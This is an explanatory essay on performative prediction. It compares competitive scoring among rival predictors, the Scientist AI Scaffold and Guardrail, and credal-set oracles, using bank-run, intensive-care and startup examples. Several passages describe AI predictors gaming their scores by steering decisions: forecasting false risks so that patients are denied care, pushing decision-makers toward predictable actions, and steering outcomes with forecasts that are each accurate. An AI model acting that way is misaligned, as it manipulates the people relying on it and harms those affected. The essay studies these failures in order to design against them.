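Suppose one predictor publishes a forecast p for the bank, and another submits a sealed forecast r that nobody opens until afterwards. Each predictor's score is the other's squared-error penalty minus its own. If publication makes the probability of a run q = f(p), the expected penalties are

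q(1 − q) + (p − q)² for the published forecast,

q(1 − q) + (r − q)² for the sealed one.

The term q(1 − q), which measures how unpredictable the outcome is, cancels in the subtraction. The sealed forecast scores best at r = q, where the publisher's score is −(p − f(p))². Announcing 1 now gives the publisher a score of −0.054², or about −0.003, while every self-consistent forecast scores zero.

The publisher therefore has no reason to steer, but it also has no reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.9. Hudson's method leaves that decision to the person who asks, who lists possible actions and picks one after the predictors forecast the consequences of each. A newspaper editor could list "print 0%", "print 10%" and so on up to "print 100%". An editor who cared only about the bank would print 0%, which lowers the probability of a run to 0.081, but the forecast would be false. An editor who also insisted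 on a true forecast would print 10%.

#### Why one predictor isn't enough

In one of Hudson's examples, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it, so no forecast can be right. A predictor that maximizes its score outputs exactly 70%, which is as close as it can get to 90% without triggering the extra care.

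Asking for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the patient's risk of death is 20% with extra care and 90% without it. An honest predictor expects a squared-error penalty of 0.16 if the patient gets extra care and 0.09 if not, because the outcome is more predictable without it. The predictor can get the smaller penalty by forecasting a 95% risk with extra care. The doctors then withhold the care, and nobody ever checks the 95% forecast. In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no *symmetric* score can prevent this when there is one predictor and people always take the action that looks best. A symmetric score treats all outcomes alike, so it doesn't reward survival.

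With n predictors, Hudson gives predictor i the expected score

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, q) − [the sum of s(pⱼ, q) over all the other predictors j]/(n − 1).

Here q is the true distribution of outcomes after the action the person takes, pᵢ is predictor i's forecast for that action, and s is a symmetric, strictly proper score. The predictors' scores add up to zero.

For each action, the person uses only the most favourable forecast. Suppose both of the hospital's predictors forecast a 95% risk if the doctors give extra care. The doctors withhold it, and both predictors score zero. If one predictor switches to the true figure of 20%, the doctors give the care. The honest predictor's expected penalty is then 0.16 and its rival's is 0.16 + 0.75² = 0.7225, so the honest one gains the difference, 0.5625.

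The same reasoning works against exaggeration. If a predictor makes a bad action look better than the best one, the person takes the bad action. A rival can then beat the exaggerator by reporting the truth about that action. This doesn't change the decision, because the decision depends only on the more favourable forecast.

Hudson proves that it is an equilibrium for every predictor to forecast honestly, meaning that no predictor can gain by changing its forecasts if the others don't change theirs. In every equilibrium, the person takes the action they would have taken with full information, and all the forecasts for that action are correct. The proof assumes finitely many actions and outcomes, that the person has consistent preferences, and that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric score achieves this, and concludes that incentives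 for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

Forecasts for actions a person rejects can still be wrong. The person can get honest forecasts for several actions by choosing among them at random, and can leave out any action they would never risk. In earlier work with a single predictor, they had to give every action some chance of being chosen, however dangerous it looked.

The oracle can also regain influence over the outcome if the actions are vague. For example, a forecast for "go to the Italian restaurant" can affect what the diner orders there. Listing more specific actions solves this, but the list may be very long. Hudson shows that people can search a long list by repeatedly comparing its two halves, so 1,000 actions need only about ten comparisons.

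#### The experiments

Hudson tested the method on an artificial problem with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences was more likely to pick actions that looked better. The training deliberately rewarded models for how their forecasts affected this decision.

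Models trained without a rival became the most accurate about the action taken because they steered the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Their average accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results levelled off. When Hudson trained models to beat copies of themselves, both kinds of accuracy kept rising, and the decision-maker did significantly better.

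Competition also reduced steering that models had already learned. It worked best when Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network, so that the two copies disagreed slightly. This removed the steering faster and more completely than training in which forecasts no longer affected the decision. The results changed little when Hudson used a different score, more than two predictors, or models first trained on historical data.

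These experiments show that the incentive works in training, but they use copies with nearly the same information, which avoids the hardest part of the theory. Suppose the hospital's second predictor knows nothing and always forecasts 50%. The hospital averages the two forecasts for each action, which Hudson proves also works with two well-informed predictors. An honest informed predictor gets the patient extra care and scores 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. If it instead forecasts a 95% risk with extra care, the average forecast is 72.5% with the care and 70% without it, so the doctors withhold the care and the predictor scores 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. The ignorant rival's penalty is the same whatever happens, so it doesn't cancel the reward for predictability.

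Copies of one model have the same information, but they might not compete. If a model correctly predicted that its copy would always give the same forecast, it would also predict a score of zero, whatever it forecast.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proposes scoring a forecast by an unbiased estimate of its distance from the true probabilities, to remove the reward for predictability without needing a rival. The designers of a simulated Earth can easily get this estimate by publishing the same forecast in two independent simulations. Let y₁ be 1 if a bank run occurs in the first simulation and 0 if not, and define y₂ the same way for the second. The average of (p − y₁)(p − y₂) is (p − f(p))², the quantity that the publisher minimises when it has a perfect rival. The three self-consistent forecasts still tie, because this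 quantity is zero for each of them.

### A predictor that doesn't decide what to publish

The Scientist AI design of Bengio and colleagues uses a predictor to estimate probabilities and separate, ordinary code, called the Scaffold, to decide what to release. In the bank example, the predictor estimates the whole function f, which gives, for each forecast p that the newspaper might print, the probability of a run if somebody intervened to print p.

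Each value of f is a definite number. The correct estimate is 0.9 for p = 0.9 and 0.821 for p = 0.8, whichever forecast the newspaper prints. The predictor therefore has a single correct target even though f(p) = p has three solutions, and it would still have one if the equation had no solutions.

The developers train the predictor on a fixed dataset. They never reward it or choose between versions of it based on what happens after the newspaper prints a forecast. They can later add those events to the data for a future version as ordinary records. To teach the predictor about its own influence, they could set up small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and include the results in the data.

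#### Steering with correct forecasts

A predictor could steer events even if all its forecasts were accurate. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a marker moves one step left or right at a time. The probability of a step to the right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is self-consistent. A predictor could move the marker from 0 to 10 by forecasting 3/4 whenever the marker was left of 10 and 1/4 whenever it was right of 10. The trip would take about 20 steps on average.

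Bengio and colleagues want training not to favour one future over another that was equally likely beforehand. A predictor with this symmetry must give a step to the right from position 5 the same probability as a step to the left from position −5. This rules out steering towards 10 but, as they acknowledge, not towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

#### How the Scaffold picks an answer

The Scaffold looks for a probability p that equals the predictor's estimate of the event's probability after the newspaper prints p. If several values qualify, it chooses among them by criteria that people wrote in advance and can audit. Bengio and colleagues suggest choosing the answer with the lowest predicted probability of a specified harm. If the harm is a bank run, the Scaffold chooses 0.1. If the question is instead how likely the bank is to avoid a run, the same criterion gives 0.9, so the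 wording of the question doesn't affect the choice.

A separate check, the Guardrail, withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of the harm too much compared with saying nothing. Suppose the probability of a run is 0.4, or odds of 2 to 3, if the newspaper prints nothing. Printing 0.6 would multiply the odds by 2.25, and printing 0.9 would multiply them by 13.5. A Guardrail that allowed the odds to double at most would block both forecasts and allow 0.1.

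Bengio and colleagues also suggest choosing the answer with the smallest mismatch between p and the resulting probability. This rule can't choose among the bank's three answers, because each has a mismatch of zero. In practice, rounding errors in the search would determine which one is chosen.

Choosing the answer with the smallest mismatch is more useful when no self-consistent answer exists, but it can be dangerous. In the intensive care unit, a forecast of 70% misses the true risk by 20 points, and any higher forecast misses by more than 50. The Scaffold would print 70%, as would a predictor that maximized its own score, and the patient would get no extra care. The Guardrail wouldn't help if patients without a score also got no extra care, because printing 70% would then be no worse than printing nothing. A criterion based on harm would select a forecast above 70%, which would save many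 patients but miss the true risk by more than 50 points.

The design therefore moves the choice from the oracle to the Scaffold's criteria. This is an improvement because people can read the criteria, test them on old questions and argue about them, which they can't do with a preference hidden in a neural network. But someone still has to define the harm, which Bengio and colleagues describe as an important and very difficult question that they don't resolve. For example, a quick run on an insolvent bank might be better than a slow collapse.

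The Scaffold also relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, but their argument concerns harms that require many coordinated errors. In one illustration, a chatbot can seriously harm 100 users only if the predictor makes 10,000 separate mistakes. If each mistake were independent and made by 1% of predictors, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make them all. A choice between 0.1 and 0.9 might depend on a single estimate, so their argument gives much less reason to think that choice is safe.

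### Reporting a set instead of a number

Heitzig wants to avoid the choice by having the oracle report a *credal set*, which is a set of probabilities instead of a single number. Let f(C) be the probability of the event after the oracle announces the set C. The baseline is f(∅), the probability after an empty answer.

A natural first requirement is that f(C) should be in C, so that what happens is one of the possibilities the oracle gave. For the bank, {0.1} and {0.9} both satisfy this requirement and neither contains the other, so the oracle would still have to choose. The set of all numbers from 0 to 1 always satisfies it too, but gives no information.

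Heitzig therefore asks for more. Somebody who hears C may narrow it down to a smaller set C′ and act on that, and the report should still be true. The report also shouldn't include any number that no such reading would bring about. Both conditions together give the equation

C = F(C), where F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

F collects the outcomes of every possible reading of C, including the empty one.

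The intensive care unit shows how this works. Suppose doctors who get no score give no extra care, and doctors who see two figures act on the higher one. Start from the empty set and apply F repeatedly:

1. The empty set has only the empty reading, which leads to a 90% risk. This gives {0.9}.
2. The readings of {0.9} are the empty one, which leads to 90%, and 0.9 itself, which triggers extra care and leads to 20%. This gives {0.2, 0.9}.
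3. Of the four readings of {0.2, 0.9}, those that include 0.9 lead to 20% and the others lead to 90%. This gives {0.2, 0.9} again.

The oracle reports "20% or 90%". No single number would have been true, but this set is true however the doctors read it.

#### Why there is always a smallest answer

Adding numbers to a set only adds readings, so if C is contained in D, then F(C) is contained in F(D). A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski shows that any such F has a smallest solution. The proof uses *self-contained* sets, which are sets where every reading of the set leads to an outcome inside it.

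1. The set of all numbers from 0 to 1 is self-contained, so at least one such set exists.
2. Let M contain the numbers that belong to every self-contained set. Any reading of M is also a reading of each self-contained set, so its outcome lies in all of them, and therefore in M. So M is self-contained, which means that F(M) is contained in M.
3. Any reading of F(M) is then also a reading of M, so its outcome is in F(M). This makes F(M) self-contained as well, so it must contain M.
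4. M and F(M) contain each other, so they are equal. Every other solution is also self-contained and therefore contains M.

Unlike Brouwer's theorem, this doesn't require f to be continuous, and it identifies one particular solution. The oracle reports M, so it has nothing to choose. M always includes the baseline, and if people don't react to the forecast, M is the ordinary answer.

#### The bank run as an interval

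The smallest set can be awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers answers that must be intervals. The main theorem about them assumes that when the oracle announces a single number, a small change in that number has a small effect on the outcome, and a higher number never lowers it. It also assumes that when the oracle announces a range, the outcome lies between the lowest and highest outcomes that the individual numbers in the range would produce. The smallest answer is then the interval between the baseline and the forecast reached by repeated correction starting from the baseline.

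For the bank, suppose that depositors who read a range react to its midpoint, which satisfies the second assumption. The bank-run function rises everywhere except below 0.01, where it falls very slightly, and the calculation never gets that low. From a baseline of 0.4, repeated correction gives 0.355, 0.304, 0.250, 0.199 and so on towards 0.1. The oracle therefore reports "between 10% and 40%". A depositor who settles on 0.4 helps to produce a probability of 0.355, and one who settles on 0.1 helps to produce 0.1, so both results are inside the interval. Silence would produce 0.4, but no reading would produce a number between 0.355 and 0.4. The interval includes those numbers only because it can't have gaps.

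Repeated correction raises the estimate from a baseline of 0.7 to 0.9, and the oracle reports "between 70% and 90%". If the newspaper instead asks how likely the bank is to avoid a run, the two reports become 60% to 90% and 10% to 30%, each of which means the same as the report it replaces.

| Baseline | Smallest interval | Probability of a run after the oracle announces it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.199 |
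| 0.59 | 0.1 to 0.59 | 0.293 |
| 0.61 | 0.61 to 0.9 | 0.777 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.821 |

The answer depends heavily on which basin of attraction contains the baseline. Raising the baseline from 0.59 to 0.61 more than doubles the probability of a run. Heitzig defends leaving out self-consistent forecasts in other basins because someone starting from the baseline would never reach them. That is a good reason if people want to know where the baseline leads, but it is little help to a bank with a baseline of 0.61, for which a forecast of 0.1 would also have come true.

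#### The even-handed version and the startup

Heitzig also offers an even-handed version, in which the oracle reports the smallest solution that contains the baseline and every self-consistent single forecast. For the bank, this is the interval from 0.1 to 0.9 at every baseline in the table. Depositors who react to its midpoint produce a run with probability 0.476. That outcome is worse than the one from reporting the smallest interval if the bank's baseline is 0.4, but better if it is 0.7.

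Heitzig acknowledges that the designers therefore still have to choose between the two rules. But they choose once for all banks, before anyone asks a question.

Heitzig works through both rules for the startup, whose self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 and whose baseline is 0.4. In this model, vague answers unsettle the founder, and wider ranges move her chance of success further back towards 0.4. Without the restriction to intervals, the smallest solution contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26 and scattered points such as 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40. It excludes 0.8 and 0.9 because the baseline is in the lower basin. The gaps are real, and a more precise calculation finds more of them. They arise because some numbers don't follow from any reading of the answer. Silence leads to 0.40 and an announcement of 0.40 leads to 0.31, but nothing the founder could take from the answer leads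 to 0.35.

The even-handed answer is the whole interval from 0.1 to 0.9. It leaves the startup with a chance of about 0.41, almost the same as if the oracle had said nothing. Heitzig's rule guarantees that the answer is true, but not that it helps the founder decide what to do.

The founder's dislike of vagueness also violates the interval theorem's assumption about ranges. In Heitzig's formula, announcing exactly 95% gives her a chance of about 0.933, and announcing 100% gives 0.95. Announcing "between 95% and 100%" gives about 0.927, which is lower than either.

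### What the simulated Earth has to supply

Competition requires the least from a simulated Earth, and a faithful simulation would make competition mostly unnecessary. The hospital has trouble checking forecasts because it can't observe the same patient both with and without extra care. Designers with a simulated Earth can run both cases and compare the results. Running all eleven of the editor's possible forecasts, at 9 hours each, takes about four days. Competition is more useful when people have only predictors they can't inspect, or when they want to train a fast predictor to replace the slow simulation.

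The Scientist AI's Scaffold needs the simulated outcome of each forecast it might print and, for comparison, the outcome if it prints none. If forecasts are whole percentages, that takes 102 simulation runs, or about 38 days. The simulation also has to show whether the specified harm occurs, which is easy for a bank run but much harder for a harm such as a gradual loss of human control.

Heitzig's oracle also requires information about how people react to sets. If the designers trust the interval theorem's assumptions, they need only the baseline and the repeated corrections. From a baseline of 0.4, nine runs get within one percentage point of 0.1 in just over three days. Checking how depositors react to every range with whole-percentage endpoints would take 5,151 runs, or more than five years on one machine. Without the restriction to intervals, the number of readings can grow from 1 to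 2, 4, 16 and then 65,536 over the first few applications of F.

All these methods depend on how people would react to answers the oracle never announces, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate those reactions. Suppose an oracle estimates that announcing exactly 0.4 would make the probability of a run 0.62, when the true figure is 0.355. Repeatedly correcting the answer would then raise it to 0.9, and the oracle would report "between 40% and 90%". If it never announces exactly 0.4, no record will directly contradict the wrong estimate.

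Heitzig's design allows training on the records that do exist. A set of probabilities is hard to score because "between 0% and 100%" is never wrong, so Heitzig would score a network that predicts a single probability for each possible report. A separate search then uses these predictions to find the smallest solution. The network can't set the report directly, but its untested predictions determine where the interval ends.

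People could test more reactions by occasionally publishing other answers, as Hudson does for actions by choosing some at random. But they wouldn't publish a forecast of "90%" for a healthy bank to see whether it caused a run. A simulated Earth can try that forecast without hurting anyone, but the designers then have to trust a simulated reaction that they haven't tested in the real world.
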